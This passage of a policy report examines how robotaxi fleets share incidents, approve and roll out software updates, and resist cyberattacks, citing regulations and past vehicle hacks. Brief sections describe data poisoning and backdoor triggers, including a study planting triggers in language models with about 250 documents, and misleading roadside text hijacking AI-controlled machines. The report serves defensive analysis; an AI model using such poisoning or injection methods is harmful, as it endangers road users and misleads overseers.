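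Austin's demand was also broad. It would have stopped the service for more than eight hours a day until Waymo could guarantee that its cars would comply with the law, which no company can honestly guarantee. Keeping the cars off streets with scheduled bus stops while buses were due would have removed much of the risk and disrupted the service far less. The district would have had to share its bus timetable, and late buses would have been a problem. Even so, a limit like this would have been a better choice in November 2025 than a citywide halt or no restriction.

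### Sharing between rival companies

A flooded road is just as dangerous to another company's cars. The ITF recommends formal protocols, like those in aviation, so that all companies learn from a safety incident at any of them. It wants governments to require companies to report safety-relevant incidents, along with how far and in what conditions their vehicles drove, and says that data on near misses may also be useful. Its recommendations draw on a meeting of researchers and officials in January 2023, before most of today's robotaxi services operated at a significant scale.

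Companies already share some lessons through recalls. NHTSA publishes the reports, so any competitor can read how Waymo's school-bus fault arose. But Waymo filed its report on 10 December, 11 weeks after the first known event, and companies have to file reports only for safety defects. Most overrides never lead to a recall, so rivals learn nothing from them.

Companies have reasons to keep the rest private. Waymo and May Mobility told Senator Markey that figures on remote help can mislead. In 2020, Waymo made a similar complaint about California's count of disengagements, the occasions when a test vehicle returns control to a human. It said, in a post that The Gradient reproduces, that the count gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. These are better arguments against publishing totals than against sharing individual events, because a rival can use a description of a flooded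 underpass without knowing how often Waymo's cars ask for help.

The commercial objection is stronger. The company that drives the most miles would share the most lessons and receive the fewest. If three companies' fleets would gain equally from a lesson, the company that discovered it gets only a third of the benefit. It also bears the full cost of preparing the lesson for others, and perhaps the risk that someone will use it in a lawsuit. Left to themselves, companies will therefore share less than the public would want, which is the main argument for a legal duty to share. They do have some interest in their rivals' safety, since one company's failure can damage the whole industry.

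Such a duty should cover hazards and test scenarios before it covers trained policies. Waymo's fault came from two parts of its software working badly together, so a competitor without those parts would have had no use for the fix. But any company could test its cars against the scene that exposed the fault, a stopped school bus that seems to be waiting for the car to move. The ITF suggests that authorities keep updating and randomising test scenarios so that manufacturers can't design their vehicles to pass a fixed list. Sharing trained policies would make rival fleets more alike, so a single wrong lesson could affect all of them at once.

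Rivals can also confirm each other's conclusions more reliably than any of them could confirm its own. Their agents use different software and have different training, so two companies that reach the same conclusion are less likely to have made the same mistake, unless they bought their maps from the same supplier. Sharing events would help small companies most. A fleet of 100 cars that would wait 15 weeks for a second event of its own could learn of one from a larger competitor within days.

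## Who approves and releases a change learned by the fleet

Suppose a company is confident that its cars wait too long behind stopped vans, and its engineers have retrained the policy. Retraining can also change unrelated behaviour, so the company now has to decide whether the whole new version is safe, not only whether the cars were waiting too long.

### From a trained policy to a signed-off version

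The company first needs a record of each version that lists its code, policy, maps and settings, the events used to train it, and the cars that will receive it. If an override later turns out to be wrong, engineers can use the record to find every version trained on it and every car running one of those versions.

Regression tests come next. They repeat old tests to check that the new version still does what earlier ones did correctly. A hand-written rule about vans might need little more than tests with vans, but a retrained policy needs the whole set. The tests also have to run the complete software, because the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall arose only when two features worked together. A recital in European Union law, published on EUR-Lex, says manufacturers should have to manage their updates for a similar reason, because an update can affect other systems that authorities have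 already approved.

A total score can hide new faults. If the old version fails 100 of 10,000 tests and the new one fails 50, the new one may have fixed 90 old failures and introduced 40 new ones. Somebody has to look at each of those 40.

The results go into a revised safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. One claim might be that a car pulls out around a van only if it can return to its lane before oncoming traffic arrives. The evidence for that claim could include simulations, track tests and millions of miles on public roads.

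However, the old version drove those miles, and their value as evidence about the new version depends on how much the policy has changed, which is hard to establish. Japan raised a related problem in an October 2026 paper on end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the entire driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan is concerned that there is limited visibility into these systems' decisions, that the decisions are hard to reproduce, and that the root cause of an accident is hard to find. The ITF recommends designing AI systems to explain how particular inputs lead to particular decisions, so that known risks don't return. Such explanations would also make it much easier to tell which evidence from the old version still applies to the new one.

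The person who finally signs off the version should not report to the team that built it. The company should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because people who have waited weeks for a release will find reasons to excuse a failed test. Sign-off is harder when the ADS comes from a supplier, because the vehicle maker could end up approving a policy it cannot inspect. A British paper on approving an ADS separately from the vehicle warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear.

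### What a trial group can find

In a staged release, the company sends the update to a small part of the fleet and widens it if no fault appears. If a fault occurs on average once every *M* miles, the probability of seeing it at least once in *m* miles is

$$P = 1 - e^{-m/M}$$

This reaches 95% when *m* is about three times *M*. The table applies the formula to a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day.

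| One fault per | Miles for a 95% chance | 1% trial group | 10% trial group | Whole fleet | Faults per day in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 10 days | 1 day | 2.4 hours | 30 |
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 1,000 days | 100 days | 10 days | 0.3 |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 10,000 days | 1,000 days | 100 days | 0.03 |

A trial group reduces the number of faults that occur after the problem is found, while the company is working out what happened and stopping the release. If that takes a day, the whole fleet would have another 30 faults, while a 1% trial group would have 0.3. A trial group does not reduce the number of faults it takes to find the problem, because 30,000 miles produce three faults on average, whichever cars drive them.

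A slow rollout helps only if the company hears about a fault before it widens the release. Waymo's faulty school-bus release had already reached most of the fleet when the first known case occurred, so a slow rollout alone did not protect the company.

The calculation also assumes that the old version never had the fault. More often, an update makes an existing fault more frequent. If the old version brakes hard for no reason once every 10,000 miles and the new one does so twice as often, the trial group should record six events in ten days instead of three. But an unchanged version would record six or more about 8% of the time by chance. After 30 days, the expected counts are 18 and 9, and an unchanged version would record 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

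Miles are also a poor measure if the trial cars seldom encounter the situation the update concerns. Suppose the retrained policy misjudges one stopped van in 1,000 and each car passes four a day. The trial cars must pass 3,000 vans to give the company a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, which takes a group of 30 cars 25 days. If all 30 cars work in one city in August, they may encounter no snow and hardly any school buses. The company should spread the trial cars across its cities and extend the trial until they have encountered enough of the relevant situations.

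A 1% trial group would need more than 27 years to detect a fault that occurs once per 10 million miles. Even the whole fleet would need over three months, and the company would probably have replaced the version by then. Deaths are even rarer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers in the United States. The fleet in the table would take about two and a half years to drive that far.

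Engineers therefore need other evidence about rare faults. They can simulate thousands of dangerous scenes in a night, stage some of them on a track, and run the new policy in the background on cars that the old one is driving. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary of the UN rules, states that no single method is sufficient.

Near misses can also help because they are more frequent than crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research in October on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result is promising, but telling a crash from normal driving is much easier than telling which of two software versions will crash more often.

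### Going back to the old version

Monitoring is only useful if somebody acts on it. A company can decide in advance what will halt a release, such as two unexplained hard stops, so that nobody has to argue for a halt while the release is going well.

Halting a release keeps the update from reaching more cars, while rolling it back returns the cars that already have it to an earlier version. Rollback is quickest if each car keeps the previous version in storage, but the car still has to park before switching, and a car out of contact won't receive the order. The old version must still work with the current maps and servers.

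According to Tesla's recall report, the company sent a new version of its driver assistance software to customers in a test programme on 23 October 2021. The next morning, drivers reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla withdrew the version within hours and soon began sending a corrected one. By 29 October, more than 99% of the 11,704 affected cars had the correction. Unlike Waymo's school-bus fault, Tesla's was frequent and obvious, and it occurred in cars with drivers who could report it.

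### What the law requires before and after release

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs software updates in countries that approve vehicle types. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system. The certificate lasts at most three years, according to slides by Intecs Solutions (2021). The regulation covers updates made by cable in a workshop and those sent over the air.

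The manufacturer assesses whether each update affects the existing approval, as the software vendor itemis explains. If it does, the manufacturer has to apply for an extension or a new approval, according to a presentation from the carmaker Stellantis (Zastrow, 2021). The approved software has an identification number, and the manufacturer must be able to show which versions the number covers.

Regulation No. 156 also requires that the vehicle be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. This requirement does not apply when an update installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly.

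Applying these rules to cars already on the road is still difficult. An action plan of February 2026, five years after the regulation came into force, includes developing a numbering system for approval extensions and considering how updates affect existing approvals. The plan is listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA*.

Regulation No. 185, the UN's draft rules for automated driving, addresses whether the vehicle drives safely. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The safety management system must cover the whole life of the automated driving system (ADS), including after release, and is subject to audit. Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences in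 service, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

This approach suits software that changes often, because the safety case can change with it. But it doesn't specify how large a change must be before an authority reviews it again. The working group listed "system updates and thresholds" as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some of the reporting thresholds also depend on what triggers an event data recorder, which is typically a crash. A car that drives past a stopped school bus would not trigger the recorder, so the manufacturer would have to report the incident under another category or might not report it at all.

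China requires more of manufacturers before they release an update. Under an April 2022 notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a manufacturer must register itself, then its models and their updatable functions, and then each update. An update that doesn't affect safety, emissions, energy use or theft protection can go ahead once the manufacturer has filed it. If it affects any of these, the manufacturer must also submit test evidence. Updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the system does the driving within set conditions, need the ministry's approval. Robotaxis that run on a city's test permit may come under local rules instead.

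According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's new mandatory standard for automated driving systems applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The standard sets requirements for the system, while the filing rules govern the release of updates to vehicles.

The United States mostly regulates after release. NHTSA does not approve vehicles or their updates in advance. If a company determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. The word "recall" is misleading for software, because the remedy may arrive over the air while the car is parked at its depot. Both Tesla and Waymo had largely finished distributing their corrections before they filed their recall reports.

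A recall gives the public a record and NHTSA a remedy to check, but it cannot prevent the release of a bad update. The company is also the first to decide whether a problem counts as a safety defect. NHTSA's planned voluntary guidance may include a chapter on safety monitoring and improvements after deployment.

| System | Before release | After release | A vehicle that changes its own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
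| Regulation No. 156 | Certified update process; new or extended approval if the update affects the old one | Records of software versions | Its software would no longer match the approved record |
| Regulation No. 185 (draft) | Audited safety management and a safety case | Monitoring and reporting | General safety duties apply; update thresholds remain unsettled |
| China | Filing for every update; approval for automated driving at Level 3 or above | Recall if there is a defect | No separate update for the company to file |
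| United States | The manufacturer's own certification | Recall if there is a defect | Allowed, but the company still has to remedy any defect |

The last column is an interpretation, since these rules assume that a company produces a version and sends it out. Regulation No. 156 fits a self-changing vehicle worst. It defines an update as a package and requires a register with data, such as checksums, that reveal any change to the approved software. If a car adjusted its own policy, its software would no longer match the data in the register.

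Under the American system, a car that changes its own driving policy could be legal and still very hard to recall. After a month of separate learning, 3,000 cars would have 3,000 different policies, and the company would have to work out which had the defect. Federated learning avoids this if each car trains a copy in the background and drives only with the shared version the company has tested. Sending out new policies within seconds, as Agibot does with its robot arms, would not be possible under the Chinese or UN rules without some kind of advance approval for a whole range of changes.

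According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October that authorities assess how a company manages its data, training, testing and model changes, without having to approve each new model again. Companies could then release improvements much faster. However, a well-run process can still produce a bad policy, so authorities would need the power to examine individual versions when something looked wrong.

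### Who can stop an update

The company has the most power because it can halt a release at any stage without having to prove anything. But a halt costs the company money, so the person who signs off needs some independence.

A company could lose its certificate if an auditor reports that its process is unsound. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes periodic independent audits, internal and external, under the global regulation. But a company that released a version every six weeks would release 26 while a three-year certificate was valid, and an auditor might look closely at only two or three.

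A regulator's power to block an update depends on the country. Authorities in China can refuse an update to an automated driving system before release. Authorities in countries that apply the UN rules can do the same if the change needs a new approval. In the United States, NHTSA has to find a defect before it can act. California's DMV has no general veto over updates, but it can restrict the fleet's size or area until it is satisfied. Regulators may also need the power to make a company update its cars. The British law commissions discussed this for software and maps in a paper published by the Scottish Law Commission.

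Cities usually have no veto. Austin's school district could demand that Waymo stop operating during school hours, but Waymo could refuse. A city can still send evidence to the state or federal regulator, and it often has evidence the company lacks, such as video from buses or records of blocked ambulances. That evidence would be more useful if companies had to tell cities when they release a new version, because officials could then see whether complaints rose afterwards.

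Private owners can often postpone an update. Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to tell them what an update is for and what it changes. With a robotaxi, the owner is usually the operating company or a partner, and passengers have no say. It makes sense to let owners refuse a new parking feature, but other people's safety should not depend on whether an owner has accepted a braking fix. For serious faults, it would be better to disable automated driving until the owner installs the fix.

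### What prior approval costs

Approval before release can keep a bad update off the road, but it also delays good ones. Suppose a review takes *D* days and has a probability *q* of catching a harmful update that would otherwise have done harm *H*. If the update would prevent harm *b* each day, the review is worthwhile only if

$$qH > bD$$

In an example with invented figures, one update in 50 is harmful, reviewers catch half of those, and each one they miss causes 30 faults a day for 30 days. Review then prevents an average of nine faults per update. If it delays release by two weeks, it is worthwhile for updates that would prevent fewer than about 0.64 equally serious faults a day. Most routine improvements would probably prevent fewer than that, and urgent fixes would prevent more. Real figures would change the threshold, but urgent fixes would still prevent more faults a day than routine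 improvements.

Staged release makes review less necessary for common faults, because they show up in a trial group before they do much harm. Review is more useful for rare faults, which a trial group will miss. Reviewers can't find rare faults by driving the car either, so they would have to examine the simulations and the safety case. That takes skills that the ITF says are concentrated in private companies.

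Delaying a correction for review matters more when the fleet has no safe earlier version to return to, as the Tesla and Waymo cases show. Tesla removed the danger by rolling its cars back to a version without the fault, so a review of the correction would mainly have delayed new features. After the flooded-road incident, Waymo probably had no safe version to return to, so it relied on same-day changes to its maps and weather controls. If those changes had needed a two-week review, the cars would have kept driving towards flooded roads during the weather that made the changes urgent, unless Waymo had suspended its service.

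A regulator could let companies return to an approved version without asking, and let them release a temporary restriction at once if they report it the same day. Restrictions can also do harm, so they should expire after a few weeks unless the regulator extends them. A change that lets cars do something they didn't do before, such as pulling out sooner around a van, can usually wait for a review. Until then, the cars will continue to hold up some traffic, as they already do.

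## How one breach can reach many vehicles

Reviews and staged releases protect people from a company's mistakes. They help much less if an intruder gains the company's access, because engineers design the vehicles to accept commands and updates from the company. An intruder who breaks into the system that commands the cars, rather than into a single parked car, may be able to misuse thousands of them from another country.

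### Five things a fleet shares

| Shared point | What an intruder could do | How many vehicles | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accounts | Give wrong answers or, where a company allows remote driving, steer at low speed | One at a time for each account | Strong login, narrow permissions, software that chooses the vehicle |
| Fleet servers | Send commands, false hazard notices or false trip orders, and track vehicles | Every connected vehicle | Separate regional servers, limits on commands |
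| Update-signing keys | Make vehicles accept altered software | Every vehicle that trusts the key | Several keys with different holders, some kept offline |
| Suppliers | Use a flaw in a common part | Every model with that part, sometimes across brands | Testing parts, and isolating them from brakes and steering |
| Learning data | Teach the fleet a wrong lesson | Every vehicle that receives the next version | Tracing the source of data, testing, robust averaging |

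A signing key is a secret number that a company uses to mark its updates as genuine. Each vehicle checks the mark before installing anything, so forged software fails unless the forger has the key. In 2022 a software developer found that Hyundai had protected the entertainment system in his car with a key that appeared in online programming tutorials.

In their responses to Senator Markey, the companies gave the most detail about how they protect operator accounts. Tesla says its operators need a physical device to log in. Waymo's agents can open only the tools they have qualified to use, and they have no access to the system that enforces this limit. May Mobility's system blocks expired and unauthorised commands. These measures are sensible, but only Waymo mentions an outside audit of its remote assistance that covered cybersecurity.

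Aurora claims that neither its staff nor "external actors" can remotely control a truck on the road, because the automated driving system doesn't allow remote steering, braking or acceleration. That is a strong defence against a stolen operator account, but not against a stolen signing key, which could let an intruder replace the software that steers the truck.

### What researchers have demonstrated

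In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a Wired reporter, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a highway. They cut the transmission at speed and later disabled the brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Matthews, 2015, *Jeep Hack*). NHTSA's recall record also lists Ram, Dodge and Chrysler models, because the weakness was in radios that these brands shared. One supplier, Harman International, made the radios, according to *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*.

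The company's central defence worked much faster than the repair of individual cars. Fiat Chrysler blocked the remote route inside the cellular network, which required nothing from owners, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fiat Chrysler issues recall for 1.4M units following hack report*. It had also released corrected software on 16 July, a week before the recall, according to FCA US, but somebody had to install it on each car. Only 38% of the vehicles had the fix by the first quarterly report in October, and 80% had it by the following July, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the figure at 98.6% after two years, which left about 19,000 vehicles without the fix. A robotaxi company can update its cars in days, using the same kind of connection that exposes the fleet to attack.

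A flaw in a fleet server can be worse than a flaw in one car because the server can send commands to many cars. In March 2017 Jason Hughes, a Tesla owner who reported security flaws for rewards, found a chain of weaknesses that led to the server Tesla used to communicate with its customers' cars. He could look up any car in the fleet and send it commands, according to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*. To prove it, he sat at home in North Carolina and moved a car in California, using a feature that let owners shift an empty car a few dozen feet. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the rest within days, and paid him $50,000.

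Nine years later, a Tesla vice president, Lars Moravy, told a Senate committee that nobody had ever been able to take control of a Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* contrasts this with Hughes's demonstration and a 2016 one in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent operated a Tesla's brakes from 12 miles away. Moravy also said that nobody could reach the driving controls from outside the vehicle. Yet Tesla's remote operators can drive a car at low speed. They need the ADS's permission, so Moravy may have meant that outsiders have no direct route to the controls. Electrek found no evidence that a malicious intruder had ever controlled a Tesla, and reports that the company's security has improved greatly since 2017.

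The security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues have found similar problems in the websites behind ordinary cars. *Hacking Kia* reports that in June 2024 they could locate, unlock and start many Kia models within about 30 seconds if they knew the licence plate. That November, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a Subaru portal meant for employees. According to *Hacking Subaru*, published in January 2025, this gave them access to all vehicles connected to Subaru's service in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could start, stop, lock and unlock the cars, and see a year of each one's movements to within five metres. When they added themselves as users of a friend's car and unlocked it, she received no notification. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it. According to Curry, nobody had used either flaw maliciously.

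None of these web flaws gave access to steering. An intruder who can unlock the doors of a privately owned car mainly threatens the owner's property and privacy. But a driverless fleet needs its servers to send destinations, closures and recalls, so an intruder with the same degree of access could do more.

### An attack, a prank and two kinds of robot

On 1 September 2022 somebody used false orders to send dozens of Yandex taxis to one part of Moscow, where they caused a traffic jam. Yandex, a Russian company, said drivers lost about 40 minutes. The hacker group Anonymous claimed responsibility. Unlike the cases above, this was an attack. The taxis had human drivers who went where the orders sent them, so the attackers didn't need to control any vehicle.

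Robotaxis may be more vulnerable to this because they have no driver who could become suspicious. Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer, reported in October 2025 that about 50 people had ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at once as a prank. By his account, Waymo responded by stopping nearby pick-ups until morning. The orders all came from real customers, so better login security would not have prevented them. Limiting how many cars the server sends to one street would help in both cases.

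No takeover of a robotaxi or delivery drone fleet appears to have been publicly reported by late 2026, but other robots have had fleet-wide flaws. Sammy Azdoufal, for example, gained access to thousands of robot vacuum cleaners made by the drone company DJI (Fortune, 2026). The vacuums rely on cloud servers.

A breach can spread through a fleet even without a central server. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree. An infected robot could find and infect others within radio range, according to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The researchers demonstrated the flaw but did not release such an infection. It would have needed no central system because the robots shared the same flawed software.

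### One breach of everything or many small breaches

Suppose a company has 3,000 vehicles. In a central design, one server commands them all and has a 0.1% chance of a breach each year. In a distributed design, each vehicle has its own separate 0.1% chance. The expected loss is three vehicles a year in both designs, but the central design loses none in most years and all 3,000 in a rare one, while the distributed design loses a few in most years.

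The central company will probably go for centuries without a breach and then lose control of every vehicle at once. The distributed company will lose a few vehicles in nearly every year. The chance of losing more than 15 in a year is approximately

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{15}\frac{e^{-3}\,3^k}{k!}\approx 0.00000012$$

or about one in eight million.

| Design | Average loss per year | Chance of no breach | Chance of losing more than 15 | Chance of losing all 3,000 |
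|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten separate servers, 300 vehicles each | 3 | 99% | 1% | Negligible |
| 3,000 independent vehicles | 3 | 5% | 1 in 8 million | Negligible |
| 3,000 vehicles with shared software, where 1 breach in 100 spreads | About 90 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The last row is closest to a real fleet of self-driving cars. If an intruder gets into one car through a flaw that all the cars share, the same method may work on the rest. With about three breaches a year, if one in a hundred spreads, the fleet has a 3% chance of a total loss each year. That is 30 times the risk from the single server, because every car gives intruders another chance to find the shared flaw. On these figures, the distributed design is less likely to lose the whole fleet only if fewer than about one breach in 3,000 can spread.

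These probabilities are invented, and it is unrealistic to assume that a server and a car are equally likely to be breached. A server attracts more skilled attackers but has full-time staff defending it, while a car is parked on the street where anybody can touch it. Many breaches of a single car, such as tampering with its wiring, would never spread to other cars. Most real fleets have both risks, since their cars share software and depend on a server.

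Dividing a fleet of 3,000 cars among ten separate servers is a useful compromise. It doesn't change the average loss, but a city can cope with 300 misused cars more easily than 3,000. This benefit is lost if the same administrator's password opens all ten servers, because an attacker who steals it can reach the whole fleet.

### Teaching a fleet the wrong lesson

Data poisoning means inserting false or manipulated examples into the data a system learns from. The company's own engineers then send out what the system wrongly learned in a genuinely signed update, so the attacker doesn't have to forge one or command a vehicle.

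The simplest way to affect many vehicles is to send false reports. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones along nearly empty streets, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. False reports could likewise make a fleet that shares hazard notices avoid a clear street. The damage is small if a notice expires after an hour. The company can also require reports from vehicles that arrived separately, because devices travelling together, like Weckert's phones, don't provide independent evidence.

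Manipulated overrides could do more lasting harm. A dishonest agent, or an intruder using an agent's account, could repeatedly send cars around stopped vans too early. The records would look like ordinary human corrections, and a company that gives reviewed corrections extra weight in training would give the false ones extra weight too. A second reviewer would catch the crude cases. To catch the rest, the company could look for an agent whose answers consistently differ from the others' in the same way, though that agent may be the only one who is right.

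An outsider could instead change what the cars see. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes research by Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and colleagues in which misleading text in the surroundings hijacked the decisions of AI-controlled machines. Such a sign mainly affects the vehicles that pass it, but it could affect the whole fleet if the company then trained on what those vehicles did, or on the answers of agents confused by the scene.

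Some poisoning is designed to stay hidden until a trigger appears. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained an image classifier that recognised road signs normally but misclassified most stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. Ordinary regression tests would miss this because they do not include the sticker. The experiment tested only a sign classifier. A whole driving system would also have a map and other evidence of the junction.

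A company should not count on the size of its fleet's dataset to protect it from a few false examples among millions. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a trigger in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that the number carries over to driving.

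### Averages that ignore extreme values

In federated averaging, a compromised vehicle can send altered model parameters directly to the server. It can also exaggerate how many training examples it used, which increases its weight in the average.

The policy from earlier has a single number, the time a car waits behind a stopped van. Nine uncompromised cars report 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21 and 22 seconds, each from 100 events. A tenth, compromised car reports 0 seconds from a claimed 900 events. The average, weighted by event count, falls from 20 seconds to 10, which halves the wait for the whole fleet.

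A trimmed mean is more robust. The server gives each vehicle equal weight, sorts the *K* reported values, discards the *b* lowest and the *b* highest, and averages the rest:

$$\hat{w}=\frac{1}{K-2b}\sum_{k=b+1}^{K-b} w_{(k)}$$

where *w*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th value in order. With *b* = 1, the server discards the 0 and the 22, and the remaining eight values average 19.75 seconds. For a real policy, the server trims each number separately. The rule needs *b* to be at least the number of dishonest vehicles, and honest vehicles must be in the majority. The stricter 3*f* + 1 limit for drones that have to agree among themselves doesn't apply, because one trusted server does the averaging.

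The method can fail badly when uncompromised vehicles differ for good reasons, because it cannot distinguish an unusual but accurate report from a false one. Suppose ten cars each report one wait. On ordinary streets, three report 10 seconds, three report 11 and three report 12, while a car near a school reports 40. The plain average is 13.9 seconds. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest reports, the 40 and one of the 10s, and comes to 11.1, so the longer wait near the school has no influence on the result.

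A company could trim within groups of similar vehicles, such as those that work near schools, but each group would have fewer members, so an attacker would need to compromise fewer cars to dominate it. The company could also test each new policy on school scenes before release. This is probably the better safeguard, though it only works for situations the company has thought to test.

Differences between honest vehicles also make attacks harder to detect. Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that an attacker can ruin a model by making small changes to many numbers at once. Each changed number stays within the normal spread of honest values, so the attack can get past trimming and similar defences.

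Results for driving are similar. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Sonakshi Garg and colleagues attacked models that predict where vehicles will go next. They tested five attacks meant to make the predictions worse overall, and the one they designed to resemble honest updates was the best at getting past the server's defences. They also designed an attack that changed the predictions only when a trigger appeared, and common defences failed to stop it. These were computer experiments. A company that owns all its vehicles can make the vehicles hard to compromise, but this is harder for rival companies that train a shared model, because none of them can inspect the others' cars.

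Central training makes false values easier to check, because engineers can look at the recording behind a suspicious value, provided that the recording is genuine.

### Staff who misuse their access

Encryption and strong logins don't help against an insider, who already has a valid account. Curry makes this point about the car industry, where an employee in Texas can look up a California driver's billing details without raising an alarm because such lookups are routine. He thinks systems that give so many people such broad access are very hard to secure.

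Remote driving centres can grant much less access. Software chooses which car each Tesla operator helps, so an operator would find it difficult to follow a former partner's journey. Engineers who maintain the servers usually have broader access, but the companies' letters contain little about these engineers. Motional mentions separating staff duties but doesn't explain how it divides them.

Senator Markey's main concern is a hostile takeover of an overseas centre. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) quotes his warning that this could give attackers "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Members of both parties raised similar worries after a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026).

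The warning overstates what Waymo's agents can do, because they cannot steer. One of Waymo's two sites in the Philippines might receive about a quarter of the 50 requests a minute in the earlier illustration. Intruders who controlled that site for ten minutes could give at most about 125 wrong answers, and fewer in practice, since the ADS resolves most requests itself. Any of those answers could be a serious error like the "No" about the school bus in Austin. But Waymo can move the work to another centre, and the same attack on a site in Michigan or Arizona could do at least as much damage.

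### Makers, governments and country of origin

A company can also misuse its own access, or a government can order it to. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where they had no outside connection. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL.

Yutong had access through the mobile network to the electric bus that Ruter tested, so that it could update software and diagnose faults. This access extended to the battery and power supply controls. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The bus's cameras had no internet connection. About 850 Yutong buses operate in Norway, according to EVMagz.

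Later accounts made the result sound stronger. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a research institute in Singapore, says Ruter concluded that the buses posed a national security risk. Ruter reported a capability but no evidence that Yutong had misused it. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), the access also wasn't particularly well concealed, though one would expect a secret means of shutting down buses to be.

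The United States has responded to this kind of risk mainly by restricting where technology comes from. The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, which took effect in March 2025, bans connectivity and automated driving software with a sufficient link to China or Russia from passenger vehicles, starting with 2027 models. The ban extends to connectivity hardware with such links starting with 2030 models. Waymo told Senator Markey that it strongly supports the rule. Waymo also benefits commercially, because the rule makes it very hard for Baidu, WeRide or Pony.ai to compete in the United States.

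Drones face separate restrictions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise radio equipment before companies can sell it, keeps a Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk. From 13 October 2026, it refuses to authorise devices with digital components from companies named on that list, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). An FCC proposal that drew more than 3,800 comments would also ban imports and sales of foreign "military-grade" drones, a category that would include drones able to fly in swarms.

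One of the FCC's own examples shows why country of origin is a weak measure of security. A company with an authorised drone made in the United States cannot move production abroad, because the drone would then become covered equipment, even if its design and software stayed exactly the same. The flaws described in this section affected American, Korean, Japanese and Chinese products, and most were ordinary programming mistakes.

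Ruter's comparison has a similar limitation. The VDL bus was less exposed to interference by its maker because it could not receive updates over the air. A new European bus with remote updates could give its maker much the same power over it as Yutong has over its own buses.

A maker's country of origin does matter, however, when its government can force it to act. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a software patch cannot protect a vehicle from an order that its maker has to obey. From Norway's position, an American maker could also come under pressure from its government. Origin helps identify who might order a company to misuse its access, but it is poor evidence of how easily an intruder could break in.

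Ruter is limiting access to its buses by building firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, so that it can inspect updates before they reach a bus. This protects it whether the threat comes from Yutong, someone who breaks into Yutong, or a European maker. However, it also delays security fixes, and Ruter needs staff who can recognise a harmful update. Today's Yutong bus has a single route to its critical functions, which is easy to block. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to have more tightly connected systems, so limiting access may become harder the longer it waits.

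A ban can also make existing equipment less safe if it prevents repairs. FCC waivers allow makers of covered drones to continue making certain changes to already authorised equipment until January 2029. Without such waivers, owners could keep flying drones with known flaws that nobody was allowed to fix.

### What Regulation No. 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, covers vehicle cybersecurity in countries that approve vehicle types. Its companion, Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. Regulation No. 155 has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024.

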